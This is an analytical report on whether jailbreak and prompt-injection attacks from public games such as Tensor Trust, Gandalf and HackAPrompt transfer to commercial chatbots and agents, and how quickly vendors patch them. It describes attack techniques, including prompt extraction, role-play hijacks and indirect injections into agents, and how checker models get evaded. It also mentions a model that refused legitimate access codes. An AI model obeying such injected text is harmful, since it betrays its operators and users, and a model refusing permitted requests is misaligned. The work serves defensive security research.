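# Whether guardrail bypasses found in public games work on commercial AI products, and how quickly they are fixed

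## What the games are, and what transfer and patching mean

A language-model challenge game is a public website where people compete to talk a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, into breaking its instructions. The organiser gives the model a secret to keep or an action to avoid, and a player wins the round by sending text that gets the secret out or triggers the action. The larger games have each collected more than 100,000 attacks, and researchers and security vendors cite the winning ones as evidence about commercial AI products. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of a winning attack still works on a product, and how long it keeps working after the product's maker learns about it.

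### How a round works

In Gandalf, a password game built by the security company Lakera, the model receives a password in text that the player cannot see. From the second level on, it also receives an instruction not to reveal the password. The player writes messages to try to extract the password, then types a guess into a separate box, and the site checks it. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players also write the defences, and an attacker wins when the model prints a set two-word phrase.

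Both checks compare strings of characters, so nobody has to decide whether an answer was harmful. Contests with more complex goals need more elaborate checks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest against agents, which are models that act through software tools. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and in most scenarios a second language model also scored whether the agent's final reply concealed that action.

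### Guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A guardrail is any measure that keeps a model within its rules. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also write rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, or add a classifier, a separate model that checks whether an input or output should go through. Many products use all three, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

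A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its maker trained or configured it to refuse. Prompt injection is text from a user or third party that overrides the instructions of an application's developer or user. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling jailbreaks prompt injection. The two are easy to confuse because NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose (getting round limits on output) and prompt injection by its mechanism (mixing untrusted text with a trusted party's prompt), so one message can fit both definitions.

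A password game mostly tests prompt injection. No company trains its models to treat a game's password as dangerous knowledge, so the player has to get past only a few lines of system prompt and perhaps a filter. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon, the refusal comes from training and classifiers. A trick that works in the game may therefore never have been tested against those defences.

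### A game beside a product

| | Typical challenge game | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A known version, often the same one for months | The vendor's current model, which can change without notice |
| Guardrails | A system prompt, sometimes with filters | Safety training, a system prompt, classifiers, account monitoring |
| Goal | A password, a set phrase or a scripted action | Harmful instructions, private data, an action the user did not want |
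| Attempts | Free and usually unlimited | Often subject to query limits |
| Cost of getting caught | None | Possible loss of the account |

The bottom two rows may matter more than they seem to. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) took attacks that had beaten all of the game's individual defences and simulated a further rule, which closed a player's session after three blocked messages. With the combined defence, that rule stopped 75% of them. Most of these players had evidently been blocked several times before winning, which carries no penalty in a game. On a product, blocked attempts leave a record, and NIST lists bans, identity checks and query limits among the measures open to vendors. An attacker can open new accounts, so the 75% applies to single sessions and is weak evidence of how well the rule would stop a determined person.

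Contest players may also know more than a real attacker would. In the agent contest, they saw the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound on what one-message attacks achieve against such agents.

A game's guardrails can be stricter than a product's in one respect. A game can block anything that seems related to the password because it has no customers to annoy. In a product, the same filter would produce false positives by blocking legitimate requests. Even guardrails that block nothing can degrade answers. Pfister and colleagues found that a strict system prompt made the model's answers to harmless questions noticeably shorter. A product may therefore have more layers than a game but apply each of them less strictly.

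### Three levels of transfer

In this report, the source is the system on which someone found an attack, and the target is the system on which someone then tries it. "The attack transfers" can mean that the same text works on the target, that the technique works after someone adapts the text, or only that the target shares the general weakness the attack exploited.

Pfister and colleagues split an attack into a payload, which is what the attacker wants done, and a trigger, which helps get the model to do it. To adapt a game attack to a commercial chatbot, an attacker usually keeps the trigger and changes the payload, because the chatbot doesn't hold the game's password. Pfister and colleagues say the general weakness is that language models don't strictly separate a developer's commands from the text they are given to work on.

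The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the source that also succeed on the target:

transfer rate = (attacks that succeed on both source and target) ÷ (attacks that succeed on the source)

Suppose a password game yields 100 winning attacks. A tester tries them on a shop's customer-service chatbot, changing only the final request, since the chatbot has no password to reveal. Eight work, so the transfer rate is 8%. The tester then rewrites each attack up to five times to suit the chatbot, keeping the same trick, and 35 of the 100 work in at least one version. All 100 attacks exploit the mixing of commands and input, and the chatbot mixes them too. Under the loosest definition, which counts a shared weakness as transfer, the rate is therefore 100%.

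All three figures are accurate. The last would be the same for nearly any language model, even if nobody had played the game, so it is weak evidence for the game's value. The middle one partly reflects the tester, who had some skill and 500 tries. Only the 8% measures how well the players' attacks work more or less unchanged.

Transfer also depends on which model the bypass comes from. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, used essentially the formula above on six models browsing copies of popular websites. Injections that had worked on GPT-5, the hardest to fool, worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1, the easiest to fool. Success in a game that runs on a weak model is therefore a poor predictor of success against a strong product.

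Bypasses also transfer more readily between similar models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared pairs of models from a set of 20 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found no closely similar pair with weak transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier agent contest, reports that models from the same provider had similar weak points.

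Outsiders often cannot tell which layer of a commercial product stopped an attack. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tried them without further tuning on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where about 21% succeeded. The paper lists filters around the model, the model's size and its training as possible reasons for the low rate, but an outsider cannot separate their effects.

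### Why winners need a control and a rerun

Winning attacks are a selected sample, so they succeed more often than attempts in general. In the agent contest, 8.5% of all attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues later ran a curated set of winning attacks against the same model, 45% succeeded. The rate was higher because the set excluded the losing attempts and included attacks that had already worked against Gemini.

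Winning attacks can reflect luck as well as skill. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a message that fails once can work the next time. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, the number in a study they criticise. A player with unlimited free messages can therefore win by repetition and submit an attack that will almost always fail when used again.

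The rerun rate is the share of successful attacks that succeed again when repeated on the same system. Dziemian and colleagues found that many winning attacks failed when repeated on the model they had beaten, although for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. If 60 of the 100 invented attacks succeed again on the game, then about 60% would be expected to work even on an identical copy of it, so the chatbot's 8% should be compared with 60%, not 100%.

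The control is the same request with the trick removed, or with irrelevant text in its place, the version Toyer and colleagues used. Without a control, nobody can tell whether the attack had any effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly forbidden requests, with no trick, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. They drew 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier team had reported 31% using one answer per request. Part of the problem was that some of the requests were harmless to begin with. If the plain request gets past the shop's chatbot five times in 100, most of those eight transfers probably had nothing to do with the game.

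How a study defines an attempt and how it judges success can change the numbers just as much. The attack success rate is successful attacks divided by attempts, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. The agent contest recorded 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that players submitted for judging. A game judges success by comparing strings, but a test on a chatbot often needs a person or a model to decide whether an answer was harmful, and judges make mistakes at different rates on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

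### The clock for a patch

A patch is any change meant to stop a known bypass. Ordinary software security has a settled sequence for handling flaws. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates this work, lists the phases as discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment, and assigns confirmation of the fix to the person who reported the flaw. For AI products, four dates are enough: the report, the vendor's acknowledgement, the fix, and a repeat test showing that the bypass no longer works. Time to fix is the number of days between the vendor learning of the bypass and making a change that stops it, confirmed by a repeat test where one exists.

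The third date is often the hardest to find. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers change a model's weights, safety policies and serving systems while the address that customers' software calls stays the same. A bypass can therefore stop working without an announcement, or because of an unrelated update. If a tester finds that it works on day 10 but not on day 30, people outside the company can conclude only that something changed in between.

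One failed repeat proves little, and neither does one success prove much, because results vary by chance. If a bypass used to work one time in five, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time even without a fix. It takes 14 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

The breadth of a fix matters as much as its speed. The narrowest fix blocks one text, and a small rewording may get around it, while a broader fix blocks the technique. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by showing several defences one example of each of six jailbreak techniques, from which a language model generated many imitations. A text-pattern filter and a retrained classifier both cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 15. On variants that neither had seen, the filter lost much more of its effectiveness, while the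 classifier still cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15 and refused hardly any more harmless requests. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the laboratory test used existing attack methods and no live opponents probed the new classifier.

*PatchBench* (Canesse and Le Bail, 2026) describes two ways a repair can pass its own test and still be bad. It can block the known prompts but miss close variants, or it can block everything similar to the known prompts, including innocent questions. Retesting with only the reported text would not detect either problem.

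The vendor can also replace the model, which may end a bypass that nobody has studied or reopen an old one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a defence which works at launch can weaken after a model update, and recommends treating every update as a security event. A repair date for one model therefore may not hold for its successor.

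### Why games seldom patch

Makers of a game that people are meant to beat have little reason to patch it. A leaked password harms nobody, an unbeatable level drives players away, and every success adds to the data the organisers wanted. Changing a defence partway through would also make it harder to compare defences. Lakera did tighten a check on Gandalf's fourth level that had let too much through, and it advertised an "ever-evolving" final level, but such changes adjust the difficulty, as in any other game. If a trick still works on a game after two years, the organisers have left it alone, which is almost no evidence of how fast a company would fix the same flaw in a commercial product.

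## Tensor Trust: game attacks tried on commercial chatbots

Around September 2023, the makers of Tensor Trust, a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, took attacks that had worked in their game and tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The vendors have since replaced the models behind those chatbots, so the results don't describe current products. This section still covers the test in detail because it included a control and because its main result is easy to overinterpret.

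### The game and its data

In Tensor Trust, each player protects a simulated bank account with an opening text, a secret access code and a closing text. The game inserts an attacker's input between the two texts and sends the result to a language model. If the model replies "access granted", the attacker takes part of the balance. Otherwise the defender earns a small sum. Attackers can't see the defence, but they can learn from the model's replies.

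The game accepts a defence only if the model lets in someone who enters the right access code. This stops defenders from winning by making the model refuse everybody, which no real application could do. Many players wrote the code into the defence itself, so attackers could get the model to reveal the code and then enter it, which Toyer and colleagues call prompt extraction. Attackers could also get the model to grant access without the code, which the researchers call prompt hijacking.

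The first version of the paper, from November 2023, came with 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences, all run on the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The version for the 2024 ICLR conference came with 563,349 attacks, 294,680 of them distinct, and 118,377 defences. By then defenders could also choose Claude Instant or Google's PaLM to guard their accounts. But the later version's analysis and benchmarks use only the first 127,000 or so attacks, so its findings about attack strategies come from less than a quarter of the data and from one model.

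### Three attacks, three chatbots

For the transfer test, the researchers asked chatbots for a joke about Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, because the request was harmless but usually refused. They adapted attacks from the game by replacing the game's goal with the joke request and keeping most of the rest. Three attacks showed promise on one wording of the request. The researchers then tried these three on each chatbot with ten wordings, which made 30 combinations of chatbot and wording per attack. For comparison, they sent the plain request and a dummy attack that put the request after a passage from a bicycle review.

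One attack reliably got the joke out of all three chatbots. The other two did no better than the bicycle review.

Both of the attacks that failed had looked promising at first, probably because of luck or something peculiar to the one wording. If Toyer and colleagues had stopped after those early results, they could have reported that all three attacks transferred.

One success in three is also very weak evidence about the other attacks in the dataset. If the three attacks had been a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks that transfer would run from about 1% to 91%. At the lower end, where 0.84% of attacks transfer, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − 0.0084)³, or about 2.5%. At the upper end, where 90.6% transfer, the chance of at most one success is also about 2.5%. A random sample of 100 attacks with 33 successes would have given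 an interval of roughly 24% to 43%.

Even the wide interval doesn't strictly apply, because the three attacks were not a random sample. The researchers chose them because they seemed promising and don't report how many others they tried first. The ten wordings and three chatbots show how dependable each attack was, but the sample still contains only three attacks.

The test shows that some attacks from the game work on commercial chatbots. With a new payload, a message written to get past another player's prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo also got past refusals that three companies had trained into their chatbots. A prompt injection attack therefore also worked as a jailbreak, which could not have been assumed. The results for Claude and Bard are stronger evidence of transfer than the result for ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5 at the time and was probably similar to the model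 used in the game. The guardrail was also a light one, since a vendor loses little if its chatbot tells a joke about a head of state.

### Harder requests and easier targets

The game attacks alone were not enough for a more serious request. Microsoft's Bing Chat and the writing assistant Notion AI both refused to explain how to make a bomb when the researchers asked directly. Both complied after the researchers combined a stock opening from the game data with their own jailbreak, which used techniques learned from players. The answers named the ingredients of black powder, the traditional gunpowder, which are widely known.

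Toyer and colleagues conclude that game attacks sometimes work on real applications almost verbatim but need manual changes to cause the most serious failures. In the terms used earlier, the technique transferred rather than the exact text. The handwritten jailbreak might have worked without the opening from the game. The researchers compared their combined prompt with the bare request, but they report no trial of the jailbreak alone.

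The researchers also looked for applications vulnerable to prompt injection, which is what the game trains people to do. A little effort was usually enough to override the applications' system prompts, so they couldn't be used to test whether the game's more sophisticated attacks worked measurably better than simple instructions. An attacker in 2023 who wanted to override an ordinary product's system prompt would have gained little from reading the Tensor Trust data.

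### Why the benchmark scores are not transfer rates

Tensor Trust includes a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks for comparing models. To build it, the researchers started with 39,371 distinct defences and kept 3,839, after removing near-duplicates, defences with long access codes, and any that failed to admit the right code on at least two of three reference models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2). They also found 1,586 messages that had apparently hijacked at least one account, after excluding any message that players had tried against only one account, which they assumed would not work elsewhere.

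Tensor Trust then paired attacks with defences at random and kept a pair only if the attack fooled at least two of the three reference models. After a manual check, 775 hijacking samples remained. A similar procedure produced 569 extraction samples.

| Model | Part in the filtering | Hijacking attacks that succeeded | Correct access codes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reference | 81.6% | 89.2% |
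| Claude Instant 1.2 | Reference | 54.1% | 77.6% |
| PaLM 2 | Reference | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | None | 15.7% | 81.7% |
| Claude 2.0 | None | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 49.9% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 33.9% | 19.1% |

The 15.7% in the GPT-4 row is not a transfer rate from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A transfer rate needs all the attacks that worked on the source model in its denominator, and the filter removed the ones that worked only there. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 random pairs work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 100 of them also work on a second reference model. If 15 of those 100 and 5 of the other 900 work on GPT-4, the true transfer rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but a benchmark made from the 100 remaining pairs gives 15%. Tensor Trust doesn't report how many random pairs the filter discarded, a number that would be more useful for judging transfer than any score in the table.

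The filter also partly determines the reference models' scores. Each sample fools at least two of the three models, so their success rates must add up to at least 200%, and the actual total is 225.5%.

Llama 2 7B resisted about two thirds of the hijacking attacks, but the last column shows that it also rejected the correct code four times out of five. In one case, it refused a correct code on the ground that denying access because of a password might be unethical. A model can therefore score well on resistance by refusing most attempts, including legitimate ones. All of these tests ran on bare models, without a product's other guardrails.

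The benchmark is therefore good for comparing models on the same difficult attacks, as long as readers check both columns. GPT-4 resisted attacks much better than the other models while still accepting most correct codes.

### What changed inside the game

Tensor Trust shows each player the attacks that others have tried on their account. Players used this to repair their defences and to copy the attacks that had beaten them. Toyer and colleagues used software to sort 3,912 successful attacks by theme, identified 16 strategies, and tracked the main ones over nine weeks. Early on, most players just asked for access. Later, a particular role-play story became the main attack, followed by a rare string of letters that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat properly. The researchers call the counts very rough, but they clearly show that a technique spread until most active accounts had a defence against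 it, and then players moved on.

This is the closest thing to patching in the game. It happened over weeks, but players only had to rewrite a paragraph of instructions, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a vendor would retrain a model.

Shortly after launch, players at the top of the leaderboard began reusing their attacks on weaker accounts. The organisers also changed the rules in response, sorting accounts into three ranks and at first barring the top rank from attacking the bottom one. That discouraged the best players from inventing new attacks, so the organisers allowed it again but required attacks on lower-ranked accounts to obey some restriction, such as avoiding vowels or using only standard English words. This made the data more varied, but some attacks have odd features because of a rule that no commercial product has, and the mix of attacks is weak evidence of what a real attacker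 would send.

The rare string worked because of how GPT-3.5 Turbo processed that piece of text, and there is no particular reason to expect another company's model to share the defect. Some players also stopped attackers from completing a submission by using a special marker that caused errors in OpenAI's service. Neither trick is strong evidence about chatbots in general. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 did well on the benchmark partly because it resisted known GPT-3.5 weaknesses such as the rare string. If so, attacks from the later weeks, when players had specialised most, may transfer worse than the crude early ones.

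### After disclosure

The researchers told the vendors about their findings before releasing the paper. This gives only the first of the four dates needed for a patch timeline, and only to within about two months, between the tests in September and publication in November 2023. Toyer and colleagues report no vendor response, fix or repeat test, and there appears to be no published retest of the same attacks on the same products, so the time to fix is unknown for all five. They called their jailbreaks old when they published them and noted that public jailbreak sites had more current ones.

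Researchers have kept using the benchmark, however, which gives some idea of how well the 2023 attacks work on later models. OpenAI researchers including Toyer ran it on GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) reports that the model resisted 86% of the attacks when the defence was in the system message, which has the highest priority, and 76% when it was in the developer message, one rank lower. The second figure is probably more relevant to a company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models. Extra training on conflicts between instructions raised these figures to 94% and 91%.

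That training addresses a weakness that Toyer and colleagues had measured in their work on the original game. They tested five ways of labelling parts of the prompt as "system" or "user" text on 100 benchmark samples. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted between 19% and 31% of the hijacking attacks across the five, so the labels made little difference to that model, though such labels evidently made some difference by 2026.

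Other models have improved much less. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* (2026, title shortened) tested Llama-3.1-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, after the attacks were public. The model resisted only 25.8% of the hijacking attacks and 16.7% of the extraction attacks. Training raised the combined figure to about 91%, but every prompt in that test was hostile, so refusing too readily didn't lower the score. A product built on the model without this training would presumably have remained open to many attacks that were already well known.

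Good scores on old attacks are also weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and its retrained version on a set of rule-keeping tasks, and let them revise their messages after each reply. Only 1.5% of attempts on the original model succeeded, but by persisting, participants beat it in 36.2% of their assignments, with an average of about 33 attempts per assignment. They beat the retrained model in 11.7%. The tasks differed from Tensor Trust's, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the benchmark scores.

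### HackAPrompt

The other large contest of 2023 was HackAPrompt, in which more than 2,800 people competed for $37,500 in prizes. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes its ten challenges. In each, a prompt gave the model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence, and the player had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers obtained some of the prompts from companies and modelled others on real applications, so they are more realistic than the defences that Tensor Trust players invented. But players could read the whole prompt, which an outsider attacking a product usually can't. They solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

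The contest produced two datasets. One holds 560,161 prompts that people tried on the practice page, and 7.7% succeeded. The other holds 41,596 prompts that people chose to submit for scoring, and 83.2% succeeded.

The scoring also shaped the attacks. Organisers gave more points for shorter prompts and doubled the score for beating ChatGPT. ChatGPT tended to print the phrase and then add more text, which counted as a failure, and one team's well-known technique cut off the extra text. An attacker on a real product would seldom care what came after the forbidden output.

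Schulhoff and colleagues took samples of prompts that had beaten GPT-3, ChatGPT or FLAN-T5 (an open Google model) and tried each sample on those three models and on Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Prompts carried over between models, but not consistently. Those that had beaten GPT-3 worked better on GPT-4 than those that had beaten ChatGPT, perhaps because OpenAI had dealt with the known ChatGPT attacks while working on GPT-4.

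The reruns on the original models are more useful for judging patches. FLAN-T5 ran on the researchers' own machines and had not changed, and about 90% of the prompts that had beaten it worked again. All the failures came from a challenge whose secret key changed at random. The prompts that had beaten ChatGPT did poorly when rerun on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not exist during the contest. The researchers took the drop as a sign that OpenAI was actively working against such attacks.

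That may be right, but an unrelated update could have had the same effect, and at least 6,000 prompts in the data worked only some of the time anyway. More importantly, the June 2023 version also guarded the accounts in Tensor Trust, where players repeatedly broke in, sometimes just by asking. So if OpenAI did patch something between the two versions, it blocked many specific prompts but left the general weakness in place. Schulhoff and colleagues were pessimistic about ever removing that weakness, writing that "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain".

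The HackAPrompt organisers report no trial on a deployed product, so their contest gives evidence only of transfer between models. They also gave companies no head start before publishing their data, because they reasoned that plenty of jailbreaks were already public, so there is no disclosure date from which to count the days to a fix. In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues did a much larger set of reruns, testing other models with 2,679 winning attacks kept from their agent contest.

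Some later researchers have used the data to build defences. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) describes a project that replaced the contest's target phrase with random strings, presumably so that the classifier would not just learn to spot the phrase. Anyone who trains a filter on game data faces this problem, because a filter that recognises the game's goal can do very well in testing but miss the same trick when it is used for a different goal.

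In 2025 Learn Prompting, the company behind the contest, launched HackAPrompt 2.0 with five tracks, some of them for models connected to outside tools. OpenAI, one of 13 sponsors in 2023, sponsored it again. According to Learn Prompting's newsletter, the first track to open had a $50,000 prize pool and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive dangers. Players in that track had to beat the safety training that a chatbot's maker relies on, whereas in 2023 they only had to make a model print a harmless phrase. Success in that track is therefore more direct evidence about commercial guardrails than success in the 2023 contest.

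## Gandalf: a password game built by a guardrail vendor

Lakera, the Swiss company behind Gandalf, sells Lakera Guard, a filter that customers place between their users and a language model. Lakera uses the game to teach people about prompt injection and to collect attacks that it says improve the filter. Lakera's engineers wrote Gandalf's defences and included separate input and output checks, as many commercial products do. This makes Gandalf more like a product than Tensor Trust, whose players wrote their own defences. Lakera has a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are easy to break.

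### The levels

Mathys (2023), in *You shall not pass*, describes how Lakera built the first seven levels.

| Level | System prompt | Check on the player's message | Check on the model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the password | None | None |
| 2 | Adds an order not to reveal it | None | None |
| 3 | As level 2 | None | Blocks replies containing the password |
| 4 | As level 2 | A second model reads the message and reply together | The same second model looks for leaks |
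| 5 | As level 2 | Blocks two obvious words | None |
| 6 | As level 2 | A second model judges whether the player is asking about the password | None |
| 7 | As level 2 | Word list and second model | Word list and second model |

The levels don't get steadily harder. Mathys ranks level 4 among the hardest, while level 6 was surprisingly easy because its second model didn't block indirect references to the password.

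Each middle level has its own gap. A check for an exact word misses the same information in another form, and a model that checks one exchange at a time can miss a secret revealed in pieces across several. Beating one of these levels is mostly evidence about that check, so the attack should transfer best to products with the same gap. Level 7 combines the checks from levels 3, 4 and 6, and is the closest of the seven to a product with layered defenses. Mathys doesn't describe the design of the bonus eighth level, Gandalf the White.

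### What Lakera says about the data

When Lakera launched Guard in October 2023, it said the product drew on a database combining insights from Gandalf with open-source data and the company's own research (Lakera, 2023). Lakera said the database held nearly 30 million "attack data points" and grew by more than 100,000 entries a day. Lakera's *Gandalf* (2024) reports that players were sending the game about 107,000 prompts a day. Because the two rates are so close, many of the data points are probably just prompts that players typed, whether or not they worked. The size of the database is therefore weak evidence of how many working attacks it contains.

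Lakera has since made stronger claims. As of May 2026, it promises "Every novel exploit, instantly learned" on its home page. In its product documentation, it offers "zero-day protections", which would mean stopping attacks that nobody has reported yet.

The home page gives no measurements to support the first claim. A fair test would compare versions of Guard trained with and without the game data on attacks that first appeared after the training, and would also count false positives. To show that learning is "instant", Lakera would need to publish when each new exploit appeared in the game and when Guard began to block it. The general idea is plausible, since Peng and colleagues found that retraining a classifier on new attacks worked well in the laboratory, but that is not evidence about Lakera's product.

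*How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* (McMillin, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dropbox evaluated several security products and uses Guard. Dropbox's choice doesn't show how much the game data contributed to Guard. Lakera's two main research papers on Gandalf don't show this either, because they study simpler defences that the researchers built for the purpose and don't test Guard.

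### The randomised experiment

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, Lakera ran a modified version of the game as an experiment. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. They randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications. The general application was an open-ended chatbot, the summarisation application was meant only to summarise the player's text, and the topic application was meant to talk only about wizards.

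Players began with an undefended model and then faced one with a short instruction to protect the password. They then faced three single defences in random order: a word check, a second model acting as a checker, and a long, detailed system prompt. The last level combined all three. Because the order was random, comparable players tested each single defence, which is not true of the levels in the ordinary game.

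The paper's main measure of security is the attacker failure rate, where a session is one player's attempt at one level:

attacker failure rate = (sessions in which the attacker never succeeds) ÷ (all attack sessions)

Suppose ten players each send 20 messages and each wins with the last one. Only 5% of the messages succeeded, but every player got the password, so the attacker failure rate is zero. The 5% figure makes the defence look strong, but the attacker failure rate is more relevant when one leak is enough to lose the secret.

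The measure also treats a player who gets bored and quits after two messages the same as one who fails after hours of trying. Real attackers with something to gain may be more patient, so the rates below, which cover the general application, probably make the defences look better than they are.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Short instruction | 21% | 38% | 20% |
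| Word check | 52% | 66% | 43% |
| Second model as checker | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Long system prompt | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| All three combined | 81% | 100% | 78% |

The checker did badly, partly because it always used the same model as the one it was checking, so the same trick could work on both. But Pfister and colleagues warn against using the results to rank types of defence, because they had put more work into the long system prompt than into the checker. A bug also put a second, wrong password in the general application's long prompt for the first three weeks. The researchers think this made little difference but didn't investigate.

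Only players who had already beaten every individual defence reached the combined level, so the bottom row does not show that combining the defences added nothing to the long prompt. Of those players, 2.9% beat the combined defence in the general application, 6.3% in summarisation and 6.4% in topic.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the table, where about a fifth of sessions against the combined defence succeeded on two of the three models. The 2.9% appears to be a share of everyone who had cleared the single defences, probably including many who never seriously tried the last level. It is also based on few successes, since only 0.7% of players in the general application beat the combined defence, probably a few dozen people.

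The experiment found that narrower applications are harder to attack. Only 6.3% of players got through the single defences in summarisation, against 24.4% in the general chatbot. The percentages for GPT-4o-mini with only the short instruction as a defence seem to show the opposite, since 38% of players beat it as a general chatbot, 73% as a wizard chatbot and 81% as a summariser. But far fewer players reached the last level in the narrower applications, and those who did were presumably better attackers. An attack developed on an open chatbot may therefore work less well on a product that does only one job.

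### Replayed attacks and limits on attempts

Pfister and colleagues also tested whether the single defences stopped the same attacks. They sent all three defences the last message from each session against a single defence in the general and topic applications, leaving out messages that the short instruction alone could stop. Only 14.5% of the remaining attacks failed against all three.

The 14.5% shows that the defences missed different attacks. An attack that beats one guardrail in a game may well fail on a product that uses another, and a tester who knows only that the attack "beat Gandalf" can't tell whether it will. Subtracting the 14.5% from 100% doesn't give a transfer rate, because the sample includes the last messages of players who gave up.

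The 75% figure given earlier, for ending a session at the third block, comes from another replay of every message in the sessions that had got past all three single defences. The players didn't know about any such limit, and would presumably have been more careful if they had.

A limit on attempts works mainly by making it harder to experiment. In the general application, players who beat the combined defence sent an average of 42 messages with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 87 with GPT-4. Few of them could have succeeded if three blocked messages had ended the session.

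An attacker can respond by practicing on games and open models, where experimenting is easy, and then need only a few tries on the real target. The transfer rate therefore matters more for products with strict limits, because attackers need an attack that already works. The rerun rate matters too. An attack that works one time in five and triggers a block whenever it fails has about a 49% chance of succeeding before the third block.

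The rule would also shut out some legitimate users. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence wrongly blocked 2.2% of ordinary requests but 32.2% of a small set that the researchers had written to resemble attacks, such as innocent questions about ciphers. If each message has the same independent chance of being wrongly blocked, a three-block limit would end about 0.1% of ten-message conversations made up of ordinary requests and about 67% of those made up of requests that resemble attacks. The rule might be acceptable for a general chatbot, but probably not for a help desk that answers questions about passwords.

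The researchers caution that the game's "narrow scope limits scalability and generalizability to diverse LLM applications". Every player was trying to extract a single word, and all three models came from one company. A product that handles email or money can fail in many ways that a password game doesn't test.

### Agent Breaker

Lakera addressed some of these limits with Gandalf: Agent Breaker, which launched on 20 August 2025, according to a beta tester's post, *Lakera Gandalf*. The game replaced the password with ten imitation AI applications, including a travel planner, a code reviewer and a legal assistant, each with five levels.

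The players' goals are more like those of a real attacker, such as putting a phishing link into a holiday itinerary or sending staff an email in the chief executive's name. In six of the ten applications, the attack is indirect, arriving in content such as a web page, an uploaded PDF or the description of a software tool. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) matches every application to published reports of similar weaknesses in real systems.

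The game still simplifies real attacks. Each challenge covers one call to the model at one moment in an agent's work, which the researchers call a threat snapshot. Players don't have to get the poisoned web page into the agent's search results first, and the researchers say their method can't estimate how likely that is. Players also get a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt, so they can see when they are getting closer, while a real attacker would often see much less.

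Lakera says that anything players can break in Gandalf "can be broken in production", but the company's own paper is much more cautious. In it, Bazinska and colleagues say that the attacks are closely fitted to the applications they target and that moving them elsewhere is "non-trivial". To check their benchmark, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite attacks for ten new applications with similar entry points but different goals. Some still worked, but the attacks' overall quality fell substantially.

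Lakera's slogan may be true of the general weakness, since the applications imitate flaws that people have found in real products. It is doubtful for the technique, at least when a language model adapts the attack, and the paper has no evidence that it is true of the exact text. The researchers argued that releasing the data was reasonably safe because the attacks transferred poorly. If they are right, the data is also less useful as evidence about other products.

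### Changing the model underneath

The attacks came from a closed trial before the launch, in which 947 people played against one of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. They produced 194,331 distinct attacks, and 10,935 of these (5.6%) scored above the 75 points needed to advance.

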